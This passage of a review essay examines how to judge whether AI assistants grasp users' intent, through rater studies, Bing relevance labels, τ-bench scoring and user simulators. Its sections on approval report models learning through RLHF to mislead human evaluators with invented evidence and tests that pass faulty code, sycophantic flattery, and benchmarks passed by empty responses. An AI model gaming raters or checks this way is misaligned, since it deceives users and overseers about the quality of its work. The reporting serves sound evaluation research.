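| 1 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 68% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 70% |

Hiring more raters raises the overall score, but never above 70%. The extra raters correct occasional mistakes on ordinary requests but make the majority answer to a misleading request almost certain to be wrong.

With more than two possible readings, a group's most popular answer can be right even if each member is usually wrong. Lau and colleagues' Chinese listeners chose the right meaning out of four 44% of the time. If their wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other three meanings, the right one would have been the most popular, and a larger group would have been more likely to pick it. If most of the wrong answers had gone to one natural-sounding reading, that reading could have been the most popular instead.

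Raters who see only the same message probably share many of their mistakes, but the experiments on individual accuracy don't show how many.

### Hard cases and ordinary conversation

These results may understate how well people communicate. Keysar and Henly deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, and Lau and colleagues assigned meanings at random. In ordinary life, "What have you been up to?" is usually a friendly question, so a listener who takes it that way will usually be right. When meanings were assigned at random, the same listener would have been right only a quarter of the time. Most everyday requests, such as "Translate this report into French", are also much clearer than the sentences in these studies.

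Some of the scoring was also demanding. It required people to predict a partner's exact answer on a seven-point scale, though a guess one point off may be close enough for most purposes. In the tests of empathic accuracy, the men weren't asking for anything, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well people understand a request that someone wants them to understand. Surrogates had to predict choices about rare and frightening situations that the patients might never have thought about.

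In ordinary conversation, people can also repair misunderstandings. A listener can look puzzled or ask which report the speaker means, and a speaker who gets an odd reply can rephrase. Lau and colleagues accept that their findings apply less directly to conversation, because their participants couldn't do any of this.

But Lau and colleagues don't think conversation solves the problem entirely. Their participants at least knew that every phrase was ambiguous, while people in ordinary conversation may have no reason to suspect a misunderstanding. They describe an earlier study of hospital doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the piece of information that the departing doctor considered most important, although both thought the handover had gone well. The incoming doctors may have heard the information and ranked it lower,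 so this doesn't mean 60% of the handovers failed.

Attempts to correct a misunderstanding can also create new ones. Lau and colleagues describe a customer named Y. Bassok who was booking a ticket by telephone. When the travel agent asked for his first initial, he said "Y", but she heard "why" and began explaining the reason she needed it. He cleared that up and spelled out his surname, but she took the last two letters for "OK" and issued a ticket to Y. Bass.

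Being able to correct misunderstandings helps people who are talking to each other more than it helps outside raters. Someone who labels a single message can't ask the user anything or see the user's reaction to a wrong guess. This is closer to reading an e-mail, and Lau and colleagues say their results apply directly to that kind of one-way communication. Raters who can read the whole conversation will see some misunderstandings corrected, but they still depend on the questions someone else asked.

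## How outside labels compare with what users meant

People often misread one another in psychology experiments, but those experiments don't measure how good the labels in AI datasets are. To measure that, a researcher has to collect outside labels for something a person wrote or did, then compare them with that person's own account. Comparing a model's answers with the same account shows whether the model already does better than the labellers.

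### Emotions in social media posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload posts they had written in the past year. The users ticked every emotion they thought each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts from the same list. Three shared the user's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, all current in 2024, also labelled the posts. People and models faced the same task in this study, whereas *ThoughtTrace* had no scores for human readers.

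Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and scored the result against the author's labels. Precision is the share of the group's labels that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the group also chose. F1, as in *IntentGrasp*, combines the two, and a perfect score is 1. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as a common one such as joy.

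| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who shared the author's background | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Other people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All three groups did badly. The models' lead came from recall. They found half of the emotions that authors reported, but their labels were no more likely to be right than those of people from the author's own background. Voting may explain part of the lead, because it removed any emotion that only one of three people noticed. The models generally agreed with one another more than the people did, so voting would have removed fewer of their labels. People who shared the author's background did at least as well as the models on grief, sadness and curiosity.

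The labellers had little trouble with posts that included words like "happy" or "thank you". They did worst on posts with few verbal clues, such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other posts they did badly on came from Reddit discussions they couldn't see.

The authors' labels are also imperfect. Authors labeled their posts up to a year after writing them, and some chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. Careless labeling by authors would lower every group's score, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the scores themselves. A request to an assistant should also be easier to interpret than these posts, because the user is trying to tell the assistant what to do.

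Li and colleagues cite similar work by Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy (2019), who compared the sarcasm authors said they intended with the sarcasm other people perceived. Which one a developer should measure depends on the use. A company moderating posts may need to know how readers will take a remark. But when a user tells an assistant "Great, another rewrite", a good reply depends on whether the user is pleased.

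### Real searchers at Bing

Search companies have dealt with this problem for much longer. They pay people to judge whether web pages are relevant to queries somebody else typed, then use the labels to test and train their search engines. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) checked several kinds of labeller at Microsoft's Bing against people who had done the searching.

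Most of the searchers were Microsoft employees and contractors doing their normal work, and others were members of the public who sent feedback. They marked at least two results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search, while looking at the full page of results. This produced about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A labeller was accurate on a pair if it gave the preferred result the higher score.

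| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

The percentages show that an early model, now long out of date, matched searchers' preferences better than the people Microsoft paid to judge them. Because the percentages are relative, they don't show how often any labeller was right.

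Some of the human errors were systematic. People often type the name of a website because they want to go there, and labellers who don't realise this fail to reward the search engine for finding the site.

GPT-4's success depended on its prompt. Thomas and colleagues tried different prompts and kept the one whose labels best matched the searchers' own. They tested whether a prompt chosen this way would also work on new documents, using 3,000 labelled documents from a public collection of search results. They split the documents in half at random 1,000 times, and each time the prompt that did best on one half beat the basic prompt on the other. But agreement with the human assessors varied with small changes in wording, from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.72 across 42 paraphrases of a single prompt.

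The test queries also came with descriptions of what the searcher needed. Thomas and colleagues expect their labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which have no descriptions. An assistant told only to "clean up this report" likewise has no description of what the user needs.

### The dispute over AI relevance labels

Researchers disagree about whether a model that can label search results better than crowd workers should replace human judges altogether. The debate goes back to 2023, when *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* set out several ways to divide the work between people and machines and warned against abandoning human judges.

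Much of the argument concerns the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1991 to compare search systems. In 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues had a language model label results from 75 TREC systems, then ranked the systems by their scores under those labels. They compared this ranking with one based on human labels and found a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They concluded that the model's labels could replace human ones.

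Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that a high tau is easy to get when some systems are plainly worse than others. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, which means the language model's labels and the human labels disagreed about which system was better in 24% of pairs. Some of this disagreement could be noise, since people had judged only 27 queries. But Clarke and Dietz had also submitted a system designed to exploit the method by using a language model to choose its results. It ranked fifth by the language model's labels and 28th by the human labels.

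They then simulated every system using the labelling model to reorder its results. The reordering improved the systems according to human labels, so the model was good at finding relevant pages. But it was nearly useless for evaluating those same systems. Under the model's labels, 12 of them scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that rewards putting the best results first, while under human labels they scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the top five, tau was −0.40, so the two rankings were closer to opposite than to identical.

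Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that no system can score higher than the answer key. If a model writes the key, a system that finds something better than the model's choice loses marks. Soboroff acknowledges that human labels set the same kind of limit, but accepts it because search systems are supposed to understand documents and needs as well as people do.

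Soboroff says that at TREC, the person who invented a topic usually decides which documents are relevant to it. Clarke and Dietz likewise think people can set the standard because they carry out real tasks that require information. Bing's searchers meet that condition, but its crowd workers don't. Both sides can therefore agree that the person with the need has the final say. They disagree about who should stand in when that person is unavailable. Clarke and Dietz's figures can't settle this because they treated the human labels as correct without checking them against searchers' own judgments.

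Researchers had not resolved the dispute by late 2026. Models still often disagree with people about individual documents, and *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas of about 0.20 to 0.45. Many of these disagreements cancel out when researchers average over queries to rank whole systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews studies in which model and human labels produced similar overall rankings but agreed less on single topics. The circularity that worried Clarke and Dietz also remains a concern. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) warns that model judges may favour systems built on language models.

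Companies use model labels anyway. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes using them to measure how changes to the site's search affect relevance. Soboroff, with Takehi and Sakai, has also developed a compromise in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2025). People label the documents the model is least certain about, and the method uses their labels to correct the model's bias on the rest. On four TREC collections, this ranked systems more accurately than the alternatives for almost any number of human labels.

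### Where people did better

People have outperformed models at recognising goals from video. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 348 people act out scripted scenes while wearing camera glasses. In one script, the wearer puts an object in a recycling bin, has a different kind of item in front of them, and wants to look up whether that item can be recycled. Raters and models each chose the wearer's goal from four options, based on a clip.

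| Wrong options | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike the true goal | 97% | 91% |
| Similar to the true goal | 93% | 84% |

The correct answers came from the scripts, so a model could have scored higher than the raters. The raters' lead is therefore good evidence that people understood these scenes better than the models of early 2025 did. But the test favoured people. Veerabadran and colleagues used only clips that earlier annotators had described in nearly the same way, and left out those that required a calendar or a history of past behaviour, because raters found that material hard to take in. The models also received a transcript instead of the sound. And the scripts made people's goals more apparent than they are in ordinary life.

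Multiple choice also made the task easier. On the full set of clips, GPT-4.1 picked the right goal 88% of the time, but when it had to write the goal itself, its answers scored 55% for relevance. An assistant usually has to come up with the possible goals as well as choose among them.

In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) compared how people with video, people without it, and language models followed six recorded dialogues. In each dialogue, one person searched a building while another, using a faulty map, gave directions over an audio link. After every remark, two people who saw video from the searcher's headcam recorded what each speaker believed, wanted and had agreed to do, and their record was the reference answer. Another pair of people and three language models tried to produce the same record from the dialogue alone.

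Language models then compared each record with the reference to find discrepancies. Each model judged its own record, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the human one. The researchers checked the judgments of the first dialogue.

| Who followed the dialogue | Discrepancies flagged, all six dialogues | Flagged, first dialogue | Confirmed, first dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1,577 | 187 | 98 |
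| Gemma 8.5B | 1,265 | 186 | 147 |
| o3-mini | 1,238 | 177 | 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3,396 | 528 | 383 |

After the check, the human record of the first dialogue had the fewest discrepancies, although two of the models did better than people in the first column of numbers. Only 52% of the discrepancies flagged in the human record were real, compared with 73% to 88% for the models. This is only one dialogue, and the judges may have missed errors, particularly when marking their own work. The result still shows how an unreliable judge can reverse a comparison between people and machines.

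People were also less likely than the models to add beliefs and goals without evidence. The judges flagged 233 such additions in the human record and between 446 and 1,510 in the models' records. For an assistant, an invented goal can be worse than a missed one, because the assistant may act on it. Some discrepancies were unavoidable without the video, because the searcher didn't describe everything they saw.

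### Scores on emotional intelligence tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when they were first developed. The meaning of these scores depends on how the psychologists decided which answers were correct.

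| What the test asks | Source of the correct answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action would help a character most | Experts' judgments | 78% | 52% |
| What a character most likely feels, or why | A theory of how people's appraisals of events lead to emotions | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a character felt | Patterns of cues from emotion theory and research | 85% | 67% |
| What the test-taker would think in an upsetting situation | A classification of coping strategies as helpful or unhelpful | 86% | 56% |
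| What the test-taker would do about someone else's emotion | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The situations are fictional, so none of the answers came from someone who was in them. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Most people would probably say relief, but a real person in his position might feel regret because he never stood up to the supervisor.

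The last two tests also ask people what they themselves would think or do. Someone who admits that they would brood about an unfair boss loses marks, so a low score may reflect a bad habit. A model can choose the recommended response without having any habits to report. These tests produced the largest gaps between models and people, at 30 percentage points each.

The comparison groups were also fairly narrow, made up mostly of students, with some university staff and online workers. "Better than human" therefore means that the models chose the answers supported by expert opinion and theory more often than these people did. Knowing those answers is useful for an assistant giving general advice, but the results are weaker evidence than the Bing study that a model can tell what a particular person wants.

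### When the human ceiling distorts a score

A test that uses human judgments as the reference answers has a human ceiling, because it can't measure whether an answer is better than theirs. Soboroff notes that an evaluator could swap the two sides, treating a system's output as the truth and scoring the human assessors against it. Swapping exchanges precision and recall, so F1 stays the same. For the social media posts, this means that if the labels from people of similar background were the answer key, the authors would score only 0.32 for describing their own posts, and so would a model that identified every author's intent perfectly.

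Scoring models against raters' labels can still rank the models correctly when many of the labels don't match what users meant. Suppose each request has two possible readings and the raters' label is right for 80% of users. The table compares a model that copies the raters with three models whose mistakes are unrelated to the raters'.

| Model | Right about the user | Matches the labels |
|---|---|---|
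| Copies the raters, including their mistakes | 80% | 100% |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 80% | 68% |
| Makes fewer unrelated mistakes | 90% | 74% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 80% |

Among the last three models, better models always score higher, so a developer would still choose the right one even though the labels understate how good these models are. The ranking goes wrong when the copying model is included, because it scores higher than a model that is right about what every user meant.

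A model can copy raters' mistakes on new requests only if those mistakes follow a pattern, such as overlooking that someone who types a site's name wants to visit it. The ceiling is therefore most likely to mislead developers when raters share a bias and some models have learned it, perhaps by training on labels from the same source. This problem matters most when developers compare strong models, because a small advantage from copying mistakes can outweigh a real difference in understanding. For requests such as "Translate this report into French", the labels are nearly always right, so there is little bias to copy and the ceiling is close to 100%.

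*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) found signs of this in a heavily used TREC collection from 2019. When new assessors relabelled the results, the overall ranking of systems held up, but some systems did substantially worse, possibly because they had become fitted to the first assessors' interpretation of the queries. Some systems had also become as good as people at ranking results, so the paper suggests that test collections may need to be retired after a time.

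Labels from users let evaluators measure more accurate models than outside labels do, but only up to a point, because users make mistakes too and a test can become too easy. At Bing, Thomas and colleagues used searchers' own labels to find that GPT-4 was more accurate than their human labellers. With outside labels alone, they could have found where the two disagreed but not which was right. As models improved, the team had to collect harder examples from searchers to tell the best models apart.

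## Whether success can be checked without human judgment

Users and outside raters both make mistakes about what a request meant, so an evaluator might prefer to check whether the user's goal was achieved, which seems not to depend on either group's judgment. If a customer wants to return a water bottle, a program can look for the return in the shop's records without anyone interpreting the customer's words. Assistance games similarly define success as the user's payoff, but an evaluator still needs a way to measure that payoff.

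### A customer, an agent and a database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built the best-known test of this kind. It measures agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, on 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task has four steps:

1. The researchers write a goal for an imaginary customer. One of them, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.
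2. A user simulator receives this goal and plays Davis in a conversation with the agent.
3. The agent, which can't see the goal, asks questions, looks up records and changes them. It has to follow a written company policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The only change should be the return of the water bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit card. The program also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

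The agent gets 1 point if both the database and the messages are right, and 0 otherwise. It can otherwise conduct the conversation in any way. Yao and colleagues say this check can replace "subjective and noisy human judgments". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise calls it a "rigorous, deterministic evaluation criterion" that captures whether the agent understood the task. The approach is still in use. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) have AI systems build a customer-service agent, then score the agent with simulated users.

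### Judgments inside the check

The program compares the databases without human judgment, but the people who wrote the task had to judge what Davis wanted and which outcome would satisfy her. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote each instruction until they were confident that it had only one correct outcome. If they had left out the customer's preferred payment method, for example, two good conversations could have ended with different databases. Such precise instructions make the check possible, but they also remove a common difficulty in real requests, where users may not have settled the details themselves.

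Such checking still leaves some errors. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs and traced four to typos or ambiguities in their own instructions, which they then fixed. They also acknowledge that a passing run may not be a success. An agent might return the bottle without first getting the confirmation the policy requires, and the database would look the same.

An agent can even pass by doing nothing. Some customers in τ-bench ask for things that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Passing these tasks didn't show that the agent knew the ticket rules. Of the ten popular benchmarks that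 Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it, and seven had scoring methods that could count a failure as a success or the reverse.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports similar faults in nine benchmarks about applying written rules. One scorer deleted decimal points, so it read a tax answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and marked it wrong. Correcting this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. In another benchmark, an agent had to tell managers what some equipment would cost and whether their budgets would cover it. Replies with the right totals got full marks even if they got every budget judgment wrong.

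Xiao and Cai looked for faults rather than estimating how common they are, so most automatic scores may be much better than the ones they describe. Automatic checks also have an advantage over human raters, because someone who finds a mistake in a scoring program can fix it and rescore the old answers. A check that always gives the same answer the same score is reliable, but its validity depends on whether the people who wrote it chose the right outcome and tested enough of it.

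### Verdicts from people in the customer's role

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 495 conversations between 451 people and an agent running on GPT-5.2, three for each of 165 τ-bench tasks. Participants read a customer's goal, pursued it in conversation with the agent, and then said whether the agent had completed the task.

Participants judged that 70.6% of the runs that failed the automatic check had succeeded, compared with 67% of the runs that passed. They judged the other 33% of passing runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check's result was therefore almost no help in predicting whether participants thought a run had succeeded.

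Some of the disagreement arises because the survey and the check measure different things. Participants could answer that a policy had prevented the agent from completing the task and that the agent had clearly explained the policy. Of the runs with this answer, 81% passed the check. A customer who can't change a non-refundable ticket hasn't achieved their goal, even though the agent was right to refuse. A company may want to count that run as a success, but an evaluator measuring whether customers achieve their goals should not.

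Participants could also be wrong. They could not inspect the final database, so someone told that a refund was on its way might not have known it was going to the wrong card. They were also playing a role. Nobody owned the water bottle or needed the money, so they had less reason than real customers to notice a mistake. In other runs, the agent may have found an acceptable solution that the task's designers hadn't allowed for. Zhou and colleagues warn that known faults in τ-bench may affect their exact figures, and they tested people with only one agent.

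Better-informed reviewers agree with the check much more often. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used a later version of the benchmark, again with simulated customers. Two reviewers, one of them Im, read the company policy, the conversation and a record of the agent's changes for 120 runs, without seeing the automatic scores. They then resolved their disagreements. The table shows how often two automatic methods matched their final verdicts on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. The figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 runs in the study.

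| Method | Matched the reviewers | Passed, but reviewers said wrong | Failed, but reviewers said right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Language model reading the conversation | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

Calling every run a success would have matched the reviewers 56.8% of the time, so the language model was barely useful. In 11 of the runs, the agent made a change the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. The language model passed all 11, while the database check marked them as failures. A conversation can go smoothly while the agent does the wrong thing, which is a strong reason to check its actions as well as its words.

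These results suggest that many of the failed runs that Zhou and colleagues' participants approved of were real failures. But the two studies used different agents and versions of the benchmark, and Im's reviewers judged whether the agent had acted correctly under the policy, not whether the customer was satisfied. Even informed reviewers found it hard to judge whether the agent had complied with the policy. Their kappa was only 0.31 after they had met to agree on the criteria, and no automatic method did better than answering "compliant" every time.

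### Success with simulated customers

The simulated customer is another weak point in the test. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent passed the database check in 63.6% of runs with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models simulated customers who were easier to help than real people. They were more polite, gave more information at the start and seldom replied in a few words. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a simulated customer arranged to return an air purifier in three turns, while a person took eight, partly because they gave details only when the agent asked.

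Telling simulators to behave more realistically may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also too uncertain, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. This was a small test of one prompt with one model, so better prompts may still help.

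In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tests two agents with different simulators could therefore mistake the effect of the simulator for an improvement in the agent.

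The researchers also asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the tasks. Among American participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They also compared the agent's success rate with people to its rate with simulated users at each of six levels of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was also larger for Indian speakers (18.9) than for speakers of Standard American English (13.0). A single success rate from simulated users would not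 show these differences.

Part of the gap has a statistical cause. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, then compared people's results with those same runs. Some tasks would have looked especially hard or easy by luck, so even the results of a second set of simulated runs would have been closer to the average. This can't explain why the gap was larger for some groups, since every group's results were compared with the same runs.

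Success rates may be lower with participants playing customers than with real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with participants and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62% of the failures with participants to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. Real customers can be confused about what they want, but they don't have to remember a goal that somebody else wrote for them. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model to discard conversations in which participants had played the role badly, though participants who followed the instructions still had nothing at stake.

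Simulators are still useful for finding faults quickly and repeating a test many times. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds.

### Approval without success

An evaluator who distrusts simulators could ask real users whether the assistant succeeded. Self-reports have limits, and they create another problem when developers use them in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this kind of training could reward answers that only look good.

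Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this with small models that are long out of date. The models answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge whether an answer about a story was correct and ten minutes to judge a program, and the researchers compared these judgments with answer keys and software tests. The researchers trained the story model with two predictors of human ratings.

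| Training | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong answers people approved, before | Wrong answers people approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests in place of ratings | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers about the stories, sometimes with invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

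Mistakes in the experiment probably caused some of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that predicted ratings didn't see the stories at all. The answering model could therefore hardly learn to be right, and could improve its score mainly by learning to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general ratings with longer texts, a newer model and other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

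The critics did not repeat the human study or the other two training runs, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training usually has this effect. But people in the original study approved of more answers even though no more of them were correct, so their approval alone would have suggested that the model had improved.

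Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, is a more familiar way to win approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. Some may have wanted reassurance, and if so, the replies met that immediate goal. But anyone relying on the ratings alone would have missed an effect that people who cared about the relationship might have regretted.

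Users can also misjudge how much an assistant helped with work they know well. In 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% before the trial and estimated afterwards that it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

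That slowdown was measured with older tools. In a follow-up with newer ones, which METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some didn't submit tasks they wanted to use it for. This probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. The first trial is still good evidence that people can feel faster while working more slowly, but it doesn't show how often this happens now.

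### Rating an answer after its consequences

One way to make approval more informative is to ask for it later. Someone who has just talked to a shopping assistant has to rate it partly on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can improve the rating by raising their expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose hindsight feedback, in which the rater learns the outcome before giving a rating. Since waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and bad advice can do harm, they simulate the outcomes during training:

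1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether a television has the resolution they wanted.
3. The customer rates the assistant in light of both the conversation and the outcome.
4. The assistant learns from these ratings.

The simulated outcome must not depend on what the assistant claimed. If the assistant says a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, the customer finds this out in the second step, so the false claim no longer earns a good rating.

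Liang and colleagues also calculated how well each purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,200, for example, a customer who pays $1,500 for another one scores 0.8. When an assistant learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero. When it learned from hindsight ratings, both rose. A language model supplied the ratings in training, but hindsight training also improved people's purchases and satisfaction in an online study.

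The method worked in a setting where it was easy to calculate how good a purchase was. A developer who can calculate such a score could train on it directly. Hindsight feedback would be more valuable for requests that can't be scored this way, such as whether to leave a job. But a simulator would then have to guess how the user's career would turn out, and the rater would judge the advice by that guess.

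### Tasks that leave something to judge

For most requests, a program can check part of the result and someone has to judge the rest.

| Request | What a program can check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Return this water bottle | Whether the right return is in the database | Whether the agent explained the options fairly |
| Fix this bug | Whether the software passes its tests | Whether the tests cover what the user needs |
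| Correct the typos in this report | Whether known typos are gone and other words are unchanged | Whether an odd spelling was deliberate |
| Rewrite this report | Its length, and whether the figures are the same | Whether it is clearer and still sounds like its author |
| Advise me on a job offer | Whether the stated salary and hours are correct | Whether the advice suited the user's priorities |

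An evaluator should automate the checks in the middle column where possible, because people miss errors that a program would catch. For the last column, the best judge depends on the question. A programmer who knows the project can judge whether the tests cover enough cases, but only the report's author can say whether the new version still expresses what they meant. A high score on the checkable part doesn't imply a high score on the rest, since a rewrite can keep every figure and still be unpleasant to read.

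Success can be easier to check later, once the manager has approved or rejected the report. That decision is still a human judgment, though it is the one the user cared about. It also depends on the manager's mood and the quality of the original report. Advice is harder to assess this way, because a user who takes a job never learns what would have happened if they had refused it.

Random assignment helps with both problems. An evaluator can randomly assign users to one of two assistants, then compare how many reports managers approved or how many users were still content with their decision a year later. With enough users, the comparison can show which assistant led to better results on average without anyone rating the replies. Somebody still has to choose which results to compare. METR measured how long developers took, for example, but a developer who wanted cleaner code might have been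 happy to spend the extra time.

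## What to score when raters disagree

Most requests leave something that only a person can judge, and raters often disagree about it. Evaluators usually take the majority's answer as the reference and ignore the rest. That works if the minority made mistakes, but it discards useful evidence if they noticed something else the user could have meant. An evaluator therefore needs to know why raters disagreed before deciding what to score an assistant against.

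### Four causes of disagreement

Raters sometimes disagree because they are careless. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. That may not all have been carelessness, since someone who finds two labels equally good may choose a different one each time. But where raters have made mistakes, there is still one right answer, and the evaluator has to infer it from their votes.

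A majority vote treats every rater as equally accurate. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the raters' error rates and the true labels together. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The most accurate rater labels a request "fix typos" and the other two label it "rewrite". If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "fix typos" are (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 4 to 1, so the majority is probably wrong. But the method infers each rater's accuracy from how often raters agree with one another, so if most of them share a bias, it will underestimate the accuracy of a rater who reads requests correctly.

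Careful raters may also disagree because they lack context and make different guesses about it. If the assistant could see that context and the raters couldn't, the evaluator should show it to them and ask again. If the assistant couldn't see it either, the raters' uncertainty is appropriate, and the reference answer should not be more definite than the evidence allows.

Sometimes the missing information is about the rating task. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) lists unclear guidelines, the content and the raters as the three main sources of disagreement. If asked what a user wants, one rater might write "a shorter report" and another "the manager's approval". Both could be right, because the first names the immediate goal and the second names the wider purpose. Clearer instructions would remove this disagreement without changing what either rater thinks about the user.

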